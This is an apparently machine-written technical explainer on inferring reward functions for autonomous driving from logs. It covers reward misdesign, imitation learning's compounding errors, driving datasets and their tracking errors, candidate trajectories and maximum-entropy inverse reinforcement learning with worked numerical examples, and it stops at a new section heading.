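# Learning reward functions for autonomous driving from logs and sensor data

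## Why driving has no ready-made reward function

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. Training driving software this way requires a reward function, a rule that gives each step or path of driving a number, with higher numbers for better driving. Nobody has written a complete reward function for driving. Researchers have therefore tried to infer one from recordings, reasoning that people reveal some of what they want from an automated driver when they drive and when they correct or judge its driving.

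Suppose a car carries a passenger three kilometres across town to a railway station in six minutes. Ten times a second, a network called the *policy* turns sensor data into a planned path for the next few seconds. The car's positions over the six minutes form its *trajectory*. Suppose also that the reward function adds one point per metre of progress along the route, and subtracts one point per second and 50 points per episode of hard braking. The sum of the rewards along the drive is the *return*. If the car brakes hard twice, the return is 3,000 − 360 − 100 = 2,540.

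A drive τ with states s and actions a has the return G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), where R is the reward function. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], averaged over the drives that π would produce. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. In the example, one hard stop carries the same penalty as 50 seconds of delay. If it carried the same penalty as only 5 seconds, the policy with the highest expected return would brake hard to save six seconds.

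A video game comes with such numbers. The program counts the points, and a higher score is by definition better play. Driving has no built-in score, so the 50 above is invented, as is the decision to penalise braking at all. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) lists the lack of an underlying reward function among the major problems limiting reinforcement learning in real vehicles. It adds that human drivers change their objectives with the circumstances, so even a true reward, if one exists, may not be a single fixed trade-off.

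### The obstacles to writing one down

Knox and colleagues name four obstacles. The first is the number of things that matter. They list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and the effects on everyone and everything outside the car. A designer has to find a way to measure each and combine the measurements into one number.

How to measure safety, comfort and progress is also unsettled. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for definitions in industry standards. The safety standards they examined, including ISO 26262, contain no definition of safe driving that a reward function could use. The prevailing comfort standard concerns vibration at the passenger's spine and depends on age, height and length of exposure, so it is of little use for a car that changes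 passengers all day or drives empty. Progress has no standard definition either, and it conflicts with safety because risk rises as soon as a parked car starts moving.

Merging the attributes is harder still because they come in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours lost to police and courts, or time in prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert between these. The usual answer is a weighted sum, but that may be the wrong form. If success means both arriving and not colliding, no amount of progress should make up for a crash. Knox and colleagues suggest pricing everything in money, which would remove the need for weights, though someone would still have to set a price for outcomes such as frightening a passenger. Public policy already prices some outcomes that seem impossible to price. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical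 life, the figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million.

Knox and colleagues use progress, which looks like an easy attribute to reward, to show how a sensible formula goes wrong. The reward at each step is the drop in remaining route length divided by the length of the whole route, so a completed trip earns 1. Two ride services can then have the same expected progress over 100 bookings. One always stops exactly halfway and earns 100 × 0.5 = 50. The other cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest, which earns 50 × 1 + 50 × 0 = 50. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, and most passengers would probably agree.

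The mistake is to value every metre equally. A passenger stranded far from both home and destination is probably worse off than one who never left. Rewarding only arrival would distinguish the two services, but it would also treat a drop-off one street short of the station as no better than a cancelled trip. The value of a drop-off point also depends on the passenger's purpose, which the car's system will seldom have information about. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more from a failed trip than someone going there for a snack.

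A reward function for driving also has to weigh the interests of passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road. The proper weights may differ from one vehicle to another, and for the same vehicle from one region to the next. Knox and colleagues see two ways to handle this, which are to write many reward functions or to write one that takes the context as an input, but someone has to choose the weights in both cases.

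Even when an engineer has written a reward function, there is no accepted way to tell whether it is any good. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure a reward function's fit to the interests of the people it affects. As far as they could tell, the common practice is to train a policy and judge it by watching it drive. When they applied simple checks to the reward functions in 19 publications, they found near-universal flaws. Official statistics help only a little. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven for each time the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes control. The figure covers only distance and one kind of undesirable event, and it depends on how cautious the safety driver is. A driver who steps in early lowers the miles per disengagement and may raise the miles per collision.

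The last obstacle is delay. Much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end, when the passenger has or hasn't arrived. The six-minute trip above involves 3,600 planning steps, and the outcome alone gives little indication of which of them contributed to it. Designers may therefore use reward shaping, which gives points along the way for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy ranks best. For example, a car that earns points for keeping to the lane centre loses them when it moves over to give a cyclist room.

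### Why copying human drivers does not remove the need

An engineer might try to do without a reward function by using imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce human demonstrations and doesn't require anyone to define good driving. Companies and researchers hold large stores of driving logs, which are time-stamped records of sensor data and vehicle motion, and any stretch of acceptable human driving in them can serve as a demonstration. For each recorded moment, training reduces the difference between what the policy would do and what the human did.

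*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training reduces error in the states the human visited, but deployment puts the policy in states that its own actions produce. A small steering error moves the car slightly off the human's line, where the view is a little unlike anything in the training data, so the next error is likely to be larger. People rarely drift towards the kerb and steer back, so the logs hold few examples of how to recover. Demonstrations of rare and dangerous situations are also typically missing, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out, and those situations matter most in safety testing.

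This is why the method of testing matters. Open-loop evaluation scores plans against a fixed recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's actions change what it observes next, as they would on a road. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores four-second plans made from logged scenes, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. When the same models drove turns in three photorealistic simulators, under a more lenient rule, they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

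Gao and colleagues also looked for the cause. Inside junctions, one model's plans deviated from the human path by more than a metre on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. These results fit the account of compounding errors well. Unfamiliar simulators may also explain some of the shortfall, because models whose developers had trained them or reported results in one of the three simulators passed 64% of turns there, against 36% in the other two.

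Compounding error is a stronger argument for training in closed loop than for using rewards. At least two of the four models had already trained on rule-based driving scores as well as human paths, but only in logged states. A reward applied only where humans have driven does not train a model for the states its own errors lead to. Gao and colleagues fixed much of the problem in another model without any reward. They let the policy drive in simulation and trained it on corrected paths for the states it reached. Together with an earlier round of training on logs, this raised its pass rate on turns in one simulator from 19% to 76%.

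The log is a poor source of such corrections. *Lao Siji* (2026), an experiment in adapting the open-source driving software openpilot, found that for a state the human never visited, the recording describes a different position, time and phase of the surrounding traffic. In those states, the experiment ended up taking only the car's sideways placement in its lane from the log.

A reward can measure the quality of driving, which imitation cannot. Imitation is usually measured by displacement error, the distance between planned and recorded positions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two trajectories with similar displacement error, one smooth and the other full of needless braking and acceleration that a passenger would notice at once. Displacement error is also a weak guide to how well a planner drives. *Sequence of Expert* (2025)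 found that the planners closest to the human path in open loop were often not the best in closed loop. In *Lao Siji*, longer imitation of logs produced the lowest displacement error in its group of variants, but also the most additional drives that scored zero through the policy's own fault. The overall score did not measurably change.

### Reading the reward off behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which observed behaviour looks good. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish IRL, which learns why an expert acts in a certain way, from ordinary imitation, which learns how. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with introducing the idea in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised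 all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and derived three methods for choosing among them. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), named driving as a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down but easy for an expert to show.

The method assumes that people's choices roughly follow what they value, because without some such link a log would record movements and nothing about preferences. Arora and Doshi state the assumption in its strict form, that the observed driver follows an optimal policy for her own reward. Abbeel and Ng's later encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), softens this to "(nearly) optimal" behaviour.

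Arora and Doshi's example of a driver joining a congested motorway beside another car shows what can be inferred from the assumption. Suppose she can squeeze in ahead of that car or slow down and join behind it, and joining behind takes 3 seconds longer but leaves 15 metres more room. Seconds and metres of room are the *features*, the measured properties of a trajectory, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If she joins behind, and her choice reflects her values, then 15 metres of room must be worth at least 3 seconds to her, so one second is worth at most 5 metres. On another day she declines to give up 3 seconds for 10 metres, so a second is worth at least about 3.3 metres. The two choices put the value of a second between about 3.3 and 5 metres of room, without anyone having to invent a number like the 50 in the railway-station example. Many weightings still fit her choices, including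 a useless one that sets every weight to zero.

Russell argued for seeking the reward, and not just the policy, on the grounds that it carries over better to new conditions. A driver has to brake differently on a wet road than on a dry one, but still wants to leave room. Opinions differ on how well this has worked for driving. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) objects that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a great deal of high-quality data, generalises poorly and lacks explainability, whereas *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation* counts interpretable rewards among IRL's strengths. Much of the disagreement about interpretability is probably due to the form of the reward, since an engineer can read five weights on named features but not a large neural network.

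Learning the reward also does not remove all of the obstacles. It replaces guessed weights with estimated ones, but when the reward is a weighted sum, someone still has to choose the features. Knox and colleagues note that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. The learned weights will also reflect the priorities of whoever was driving, and drivers are only some of the people whose interests count.

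### From recording to trained agent

Ordinary driving is the most plentiful evidence. As in the merging example, each manoeuvre is a choice over others that were available. Takeovers, in which a human driver assumes control from the driving system, are much rarer but more direct evidence. A takeover shows that somebody watching the system decided not to let it continue, though it may not reveal which part of the behaviour was at fault. The remaining evidence consists of judgements or scores added afterwards. People can rate a recorded manoeuvre or pick the better of two, and a program can check a trajectory against rules on collisions, road boundaries and comfort. Rule-based scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but, as Yang and colleagues observe, fixed rules often miss whether a lane change looks natural or a car yields at the right time.

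Turning such evidence into a driving agent takes several steps. Engineers first prepare the logs so that each decision comes with an accurate record of the scene and of what else the driver could have done. From the prepared logs they infer a reward function, which may be a set of weights on features or a *reward model*, a network trained to predict the reward of a trajectory in a scene. They then check the reward function as well as they can before a policy learns from it. Training usually starts from a policy that already drives competently because it was trained to imitate human drivers. The policy generates trajectories, the reward function scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards those with higher returns, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. During training, the policy produces swerves, hesitations and near misses that no human in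 the logs drove, and the learned reward has to score those correctly too.

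## Preparing driving logs for reward learning

The car on its way to the railway station lost 50 points each time it braked hard, but raw logs don't label hard braking. They consist mostly of images, laser measurements and coordinates, which engineers have to convert into features such as speed, distance to the car ahead and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Errors in the conversion matter because inverse reinforcement learning attributes everything in the data to the driver's choices. If a tracking fault makes a car appear to lurch back and forth, the inferred reward won't penalize lurching.

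### What a log contains and what it lacks

A well-equipped research car records video from several cameras, distances from LiDAR (a laser scanner), and its own position, speed and acceleration. Published datasets often add a detailed map, the route and the tracked positions of other road users. Company logs may also include the plans the driving system made at each moment.

Driving logs don't record why the driver acted. A log can show a car slowing near a crossing without showing whether the driver was looking at a pedestrian, expected the pedestrian to step out, intended to turn or was in no hurry. The route is a partial substitute for intention. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo that gives the route as a command to go straight, left or right. The command is based on where the car went over the next ten seconds and covers neither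 lane changes nor speed. A camera pointed at the driver can capture gaze, and the American SHRP 2 study filmed 3,150 volunteers as they drove their own cars, but *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) notes that those recordings are not freely available.

Some logs have no label showing whether a human or software was driving. Waymo's open data mix manual and autonomous driving, and Waymo states that users cannot tell the two apart. A reward inferred from this mixture would partly reflect the priorities of Waymo's own software. By contrast, *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) reports that expert drivers manually drove the cars for all of nuScenes, an older dataset of 1,000 scenes.

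### The main sources

The NGSIM and highD datasets contain traffic filmed from above. For NGSIM, a US government programme, researchers filmed two Californian motorways and two city streets in 2005 and 2006. The motorway cameras stood on towers 97 and 154 metres tall (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008, *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*). Krajewski and colleagues made highD by hovering a drone beside German motorways. From that angle no vehicle hides another, and drivers behave naturally because they don't notice the drone. But the drone flew only in sunny, windless weather, and half of the vehicles were in view for less than 14 seconds. Overhead recordings suit studies that estimate a few feature weights from many drivers, but they can't be used to train a policy that drives from camera images, because they contain no view from the car.

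nuPlan, from the driverless-car company Motional, suits feature-based work in cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper that presents it, describes automatically labelled road users and traffic lights, together with a simulator for closed-loop tests. Raw camera and LiDAR data cover only about a tenth of the hours, which still amounts to some 16 terabytes, according to Motional's *World's First Benchmark for AV Planning*. NAVSIM is a filtered version of nuPlan with a rule-based score attached, so it is convenient for comparing learned rewards with hand-written ones.

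The Waymo end-to-end dataset focuses on rare and difficult situations. It contains camera images, route commands and the car's own motion, so users have to estimate the distance to other vehicles from the images.

| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Size given by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, two motorway sites | 11,749 vehicles in 90 minutes | Cameras on buildings | Thiemann and colleagues |
| highD | 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, at six sites | Drone camera | Krajewski and colleagues |
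| nuPlan (NAVSIM is a filtered version) | 1,282 hours in four cities | 8 cameras and 5 LiDARs | *Towards learning-based planning* |
| Waymo end-to-end | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | 8 cameras | Xu and colleagues |

Xu and colleagues put their total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22.

Manufacturers' fleet logs are far larger. One recent set of Waymo logs that Xu and colleagues searched covers 6.4 million miles, over 200 times the distance in highD. Fleet logs are also the obvious place to look for takeovers and individual drivers' habits, but outsiders can seldom use them. In 2018 Krajewski and colleagues described data from production cars as typically hard to access and too poor to reconstruct a full scene. Such logs also raise privacy problems because they show where a person goes.

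Licences limit how the public driving datasets can be used. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data* has a CC BY-SA 3.0 licence, which allows commercial use. highD is free for non-commercial use only, according to Tactics2D's *highD (LevelX)*, a documentation page for a driving simulator. Public listings for nuPlan conflict. The third-party documentation page *nuPlan* gives a non-commercial licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, while the entry for Motional's *nuPlan* in Amazon's open-data registry reads "Commercial". Waymo's terms are the strictest of the four and forbid using the data, or any model trained on them, to operate a vehicle, so a reward model trained on Waymo's data may be used for research but not to help run a car.

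### From sensor data to features

Engineers first have to line up the sensors' readings on one clock, because the sensors run at different rates. If another car is moving at 30 metres per second, a timing error of 0.05 seconds shifts its recorded position by 1.5 metres.

Software then has to find the other road users and follow them from frame to frame. For highD, a neural network classified each pixel in every frame as vehicle or non-vehicle, and software drew a box around each cluster of vehicle pixels. A tracking program matched boxes in consecutive frames by distance, discarded boxes without a plausible match, and predicted a vehicle's motion when it briefly went undetected, for instance behind a traffic sign.

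Engineers next use a map to convert each position into a distance along the road and a distance across it, which shows which lane a vehicle is in and which vehicle is directly ahead of it. Krajewski and colleagues marked the lanes by hand, which took little work because the drone recorded only six locations. Footage from cameras at an angle to the road also needs a formula that projects each pixel onto flat ground, but this misplaces anything tall, such as the top of a lorry.

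The positions still jitter, so engineers smooth them. The highD team estimated each position from the frames before and after it, assuming that acceleration changes little between frames. This reduced the error to roughly the size of a pixel, about 10 centimetres.

After smoothing, researchers cut the recording into short scenes. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took five-second segments from NGSIM. For each segment they added up the car's speed, its forward and sideways acceleration, its jerk, its closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, and the braking it forced on others. They then divided each total by the largest value in the dataset to put features with different units on one scale. With this method, a false spike that survives smoothing can raise the largest value and so shrink that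 feature for every other driver.

The formula for a feature already contains a judgement about driving. Huang and colleagues add up the size of the acceleration, while *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) averages its square. Braking at 4 m/s² for one second and braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds both add up to 4 under the first formula, so no learned weight on that feature can penalize the harder stop more. Under the second formula, the harder stop counts twice as much (16 against 8).

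### One car and its leader

Suppose a log holds three seconds of a car closing in on a leader that is 5 metres long and drives at a steady 20 m/s. Positions are measured at the front bumpers.

| Time (s) | Car's position (m) | Car's speed (m/s) | Leader's position (m) | Gap (m) | Headway (s) | Time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 45 | 40 | 1.60 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 65 | 35 | 1.40 | 7.0 |
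| 2 | 49.5 | 24 | 85 | 30.5 | 1.27 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 22 | 105 | 27.5 | 1.25 | 13.8 |

The gap is the leader's position minus the car's position minus the leader's length, which at two seconds is 85 − 49.5 − 5 = 30.5 metres. Headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, 30.5 / 24 = 1.27 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, 30.5 / (24 − 20) = 7.6 seconds, and is defined only while the car is faster than its leader. Acceleration is the change in speed per second, which is 0 in the first second, −1 m/s² in the next and −2 m/s² in the last. It falls by 1 m/s² each second, so the jerk is −1 m/s³.

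Studies define headway differently. Huang and colleagues do not subtract the leader's length, which would make the first headway 1.8 seconds instead of 1.6. Weights learned with one definition don't carry over to the other.

Suppose the log holds ten positions per second and one of them is 10 centimetres too far forward. RWTH Aachen University, which produced highD, gives this as the upper end of the dataset's typical positioning error. The headway at that instant changes by less than 0.01 seconds. If a program calculates the speed at each point by subtracting the previous position from the next one and dividing by 0.2 seconds, the speeds just before and after the faulty point are wrong by 0.5 m/s. Near the end of the table, where the true closing speed is 2 m/s, this error changes the time to collision from about 14 seconds to 11 or 18.

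Acceleration fares much worse. The usual formula is

a(t) = [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt²

where x is position and Δt is the time between frames. With Δt = 0.1, the error at the faulty point is −2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = −20 m/s², ten times the real braking, and the points on either side are wrong by +10 m/s². Jerk divides the difference between neighbouring accelerations by another 0.1 seconds, so its error reaches 300 m/s³, when the true value is −1. More frames per second do not help by themselves. At highD's 25 frames per second, the same unsmoothed slip would produce an acceleration error of 125 m/s².

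Thiemann and colleagues show that if every position has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error in speed has standard deviation σ / (√2 Δt) and the error in acceleration √6 σ / Δt². At ten frames per second (Δt = 0.1 s), even σ = 1 centimetre gives an acceleration error of 2.4 m/s², more than any braking in the example, and a jerk error of about 45 m/s³. Real tracking errors often persist over several frames, which reduces the magnification.

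### Measurement error in NGSIM

The effect is visible in an early release of NGSIM, where Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of recorded accelerations exceeded 3 m/s² in magnitude. One driver seemed to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later motorway releases the share was about 10%, but recorded speeds clustered around certain values. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists negative speeds, negative gaps and vehicles that jump forwards, backwards or sideways.

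Smoothing removes much of the random jitter, but it also flattens brief, hard braking. Thiemann and colleagues average each value with its neighbours, using weights that fall off over 0.5 seconds for positions, 1 second for speeds and 4 seconds for accelerations. With the 4-second setting, one second of braking at 6 m/s² peaks at only about 0.7 m/s² after smoothing. The smoothed data would therefore contain almost no hard braking for a reward to penalise.

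Smoothing can't fix other faults. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+ Neural Networks* (2022) shows a vehicle that took on another vehicle's identity after a lane change, so features computed from that track mix the behavior of two drivers. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, concluded that cleaning the published trajectory data could not correct the errors.

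They later traced much of the problem to the cameras. NGSIM's makers had assumed that the seven camera views of the I-80 motorway met edge to edge. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras for vehicle tracking* (Coifman and Li, 2024) showed that almost all neighbouring views overlapped slightly, so the data counted some stretches of road twice. Vehicles therefore appeared to speed up near the camera boundaries and slow down again. Neighbouring views also differed in scale by up to 5%. Because these errors distort most vehicles' speeds in the same way at the same spot, averaging over thousands of drivers doesn't cancel them. When Coifman and Li tracked the vehicles again by hand from the video and aligned the views with a new aerial photograph, the false peaks in speed disappeared. Their corrected data cover the first of the three I-80 recording periods.

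These findings make any reward weight on acceleration or jerk less reliable if it was learned from the original NGSIM data. Random jitter should affect weights on headway less, since headway is calculated without acceleration. However, overlapping camera views and swapped vehicle identities distort distances too.

### Generating what the driver could have done

The merging driver could have joined in front of the other car, and her choice not to revealed how she valued time. A log records only the path the driver took, so researchers have to generate other paths the driver could have taken, known as *candidate trajectories*, and compute the same features for each.

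Huang and colleagues assume that a driver picks a lane and a target speed for the next five seconds. They try eleven target speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, in the current lane and any lane beside it, for up to 33 combinations. For each combination, they fit a fourth-degree polynomial along the road and a fifth-degree one across it, both starting from the car's actual position, speed and acceleration.

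At time 0 in the table, this method would offer the driver at 25 m/s the following choices among others, provided that the leader stays at 20 m/s:

- slow to 20 m/s, cover 112.5 metres and end 27.5 metres behind the leader, with a headway of 1.4 seconds
- hold 25 m/s, cover 125 metres and end 15 metres behind, with a headway of 0.6 seconds
- speed up to 30 m/s, cover 137.5 metres and end 2.5 metres behind, with a headway of less than 0.1 seconds.

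If the driver in the log is slowing down by choice, she gave up about 12.5 metres of progress and accepted some gentle braking in exchange for 0.8 seconds of headway. Without the second option to compare with, the log would show that she slowed but not how much she valued doing so.

In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does, so a candidate trajectory that changes lanes may drive into a vehicle that would have braked. Huang and colleagues begin with replay but switch a vehicle to a car-following formula when the gap in front of it becomes too small. They acknowledge that this may introduce some bias.

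Measurement error also affects this stage. The human tracks were still rough after filtering, so their jerk could hardly match that of the smooth generated curves. Huang and colleagues solved this by replacing each human path with a polynomial that had the same start and end. This made the comparison fair but removed detail within the five seconds. For example, the driver in the table kept her speed for a full second before braking, whereas a polynomial would begin to slow at once.

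The choice of candidate trajectories also affects the learned reward. For roundabouts, Wu and colleagues generate collision-free paths and then several speed profiles for each path, including separate profiles for yielding and for going first. Many of the resulting trajectories are nearly identical. Their method estimates the probability of the human's choice using a sum over all candidates, so a hundred nearly identical slow trajectories would outweigh a few fast ones. They therefore divide the range of feature values into bins and resample until each bin holds about the same number of trajectories.

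Their candidates never collide, so comparing them cannot show how bad a collision is. Huang and colleagues allow collisions among the candidates but set the collision penalty, the most important number in the reward, to −10 by hand, because this reproduced human driving better than learning the penalty did. The opposite mistake is to offer alternatives that hardly differ. Yang and colleagues point out that a policy learns little from comparisons unless the trajectories involve a real trade-off, for example between comfort and safety.

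### Rare events, filtering and test data

Logs contain very little bad driving, and even difficult situations are scarce. Xu and colleagues used maps and automatic labels of road users to automatically filter 6.4 million miles of Waymo logs, and 6,888 miles passed. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) lists filter criteria such as a cyclist losing control nearby, debris in the car's path or an oncoming vehicle cutting across it, along with searches for unusual objects by Google's Gemini model.

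Most of these scenes contain something unusual, which doesn't necessarily mean the car drove badly. Takeovers provide some real examples of unwanted driving, but their segments need separate processing. Some researchers also generate bad trajectories artificially.

Filtering also changes the priorities that can be inferred from the data. Xu and colleagues argue that comfort should come second to safety when a car has to dodge a falling scooter. A reward fitted only to such moments would probably give comfort too little weight for an ordinary commute. Filtering for clean data has a similar risk, because a rule that deletes implausible accelerations may also delete real emergency stops.

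Finally, researchers set aside part of the data to test the learned reward, and how they divide it determines what the test can show. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds on the motorway into 50 five-second segments, which must therefore overlap. In a 60-second track, a new segment starts about every 1.1 seconds. They picked 35 segments at random for training and tested on the other 15, so most test segments shared several seconds with a training segment. They report only a marginal decline from training to test, but because of this overlap, the result is weak evidence that the reward would fit the same driver on another day. Training on the first part of each track and testing on the last would have been stricter.

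Wu and colleagues kept each trajectory whole when splitting their data, training on 80 drives through one roundabout and testing on 33 others through the same one. This checks whether the reward fits new drives, but not whether it fits a new place. The Waymo dataset has several cities that appear only in the test set. Splitting by driver requires knowing who drove. The overhead datasets don't identify drivers, though each tracked vehicle presumably has only one. With highD, a researcher could hold out one of the six sites to test on new drivers and a new stretch of road together, though all six are on motorways around Cologne.

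## Inferring reward weights from ordinary human driving

Once each recorded scene has features and candidate trajectories, researchers can fit a reward function to the drivers' choices. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum of the features:

R(τ) = θ₁f₁(τ) + θ₂f₂(τ) + … + θ_K f_K(τ)

Here f₁ to f_K are the features of the trajectory τ, and θ₁ to θ_K are their weights. The railway-station reward had this form, but with invented weights.

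A reward that is linear in its features can still be nonlinear in the underlying measurements. Huang and colleagues measure the risk from the vehicle ahead as e^(−h), where h is the headway in seconds. Cutting the headway from 1 second to 0.5 raises this feature by 0.24, but cutting it from 3 seconds to 2.5 raises it by only 0.03.

### Matching a driver's average features

In their 2004 paper, Abbeel and Ng showed that an engineer can match a driver's performance without ever finding out the driver's weights. If the reward is linear, the expected return of a policy π is

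J(π) = θ · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists the total of each feature over a drive, averaged over the drives that π would produce. (Abbeel and Ng count later steps slightly less than earlier ones.) Two policies with the same average features therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the averages differ by a distance of at most ε, and the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

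To find such a policy, the engineer starts with any policy and looks for the reward weights under which the human outscores it by the widest margin. She trains a second policy to maximise that reward, then looks for weights under which the human outscores both policies, and so on. She stops when no choice of weights gives the human more than a small lead over every policy so far.

Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simple motorway simulator, where the car always moved faster than the other traffic and could only pick a lane or leave the road. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The careful demonstration had no collisions and spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy did almost exactly the same. In another demonstration, the driver hit as many cars as possible. The learned policy hit them at a similar rate, and the learned weight on collisions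 was +0.23, compared with −0.08 for the careful style. The method can therefore learn to reward crashing if the demonstrations contain crashes.

The guarantee covers only performance, so the learned weights may differ from the driver's own. Matching averages also does not determine a single policy. The two ride services described earlier, one stopping halfway every time and the other cancelling half its trips, had the same average progress, so a method that matched only progress could not choose between them. When the human drives imperfectly, reproducing the averages may require a mixture of policies, with one drawn at random at the start of each drive. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many mixtures match equally well and that nobody had proposed a way to choose among them.

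### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the human's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Any less even distribution would favour some trajectories for reasons that the features do not support. The measure of spread is the entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ). Maximising it under the matching condition, with one Lagrange multiplier θ_k for each feature, gives log P(τ) = θ · f(τ) + constant, and so

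P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′))

The sum Z runs over every trajectory τ′ available to the driver in that scene, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable.

This model allows for imperfect driving. The driver in the merging example might give up 3 seconds for 10 metres of room one day and refuse the same trade the next. Both choices could be optimal only if the driver were indifferent between them. Under the exponential model, one choice is just less probable than the other.

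Economists have long used the same formula to study consumers, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their account, people always choose the option they like best, and their choices look random only because the researcher doesn't see everything the chooser sees. Both explanations probably apply to driving logs, which don't record the driver's reasons.

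Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For one scene, the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇ log P(τ_human) = f(τ_human) − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

The gradient for a scene is the human's features minus the average features under the current model. If the human made more progress than the model's average, the weight on progress goes up. When the gradient over all scenes reaches zero, the human's average features match the model's, which is the condition that Abbeel and Ng started from. With a linear reward and a fixed list of trajectories, every local maximum of the objective is also a global maximum, so different starting weights lead to equally good fits.

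### One update by hand

Suppose a driver follows a slower car at a moderate distance when she could have overtaken it or braked. Each trajectory has two features, progress and harshness, and the weights start at zero.

| Trajectory | Progress | Harshness | Probability with weights (0, 0) | Reward with weights (1, −2) | Probability with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human path | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
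| Overtaking | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 | −0.2 | 0.23 |
| Braking | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.26 |

With zero weights, all three rewards are 0, so each probability is 1/3. The average features under the model are (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.7 for progress and (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.3 for harshness. The gradient is therefore (0.8 − 0.7, 0.1 − 0.3) = (0.1, −0.2). A step of size 10 moves the weights to (1, −2).

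The human path now has a reward of 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. Its exponential is 1.82, compared with 0.82 for overtaking and 0.90 for braking, so its probability is 1.82 / 3.55, or about 0.51. A second step of the same size gives weights of about (1.8, −3.4) and a probability of 0.65.

With only this scene, the weights would grow forever, because larger weights always bring the human path's probability closer to 1. Scenes where drivers chose differently normally stop the growth. Researchers also subtract a penalty for large weights. Huang and colleagues subtract 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. With that penalty, the weights in the example settle near (2.3, −4.2), which gives the human path a probability of 0.71.

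The size of the weights therefore reflects both how consistent a driver is and how much she cares about each feature. Wu and colleagues write the exponent as βR, where a high β describes a driver who nearly always takes the path with the highest reward. Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every weight, so they set β to 1.

### From road networks to continuous motion

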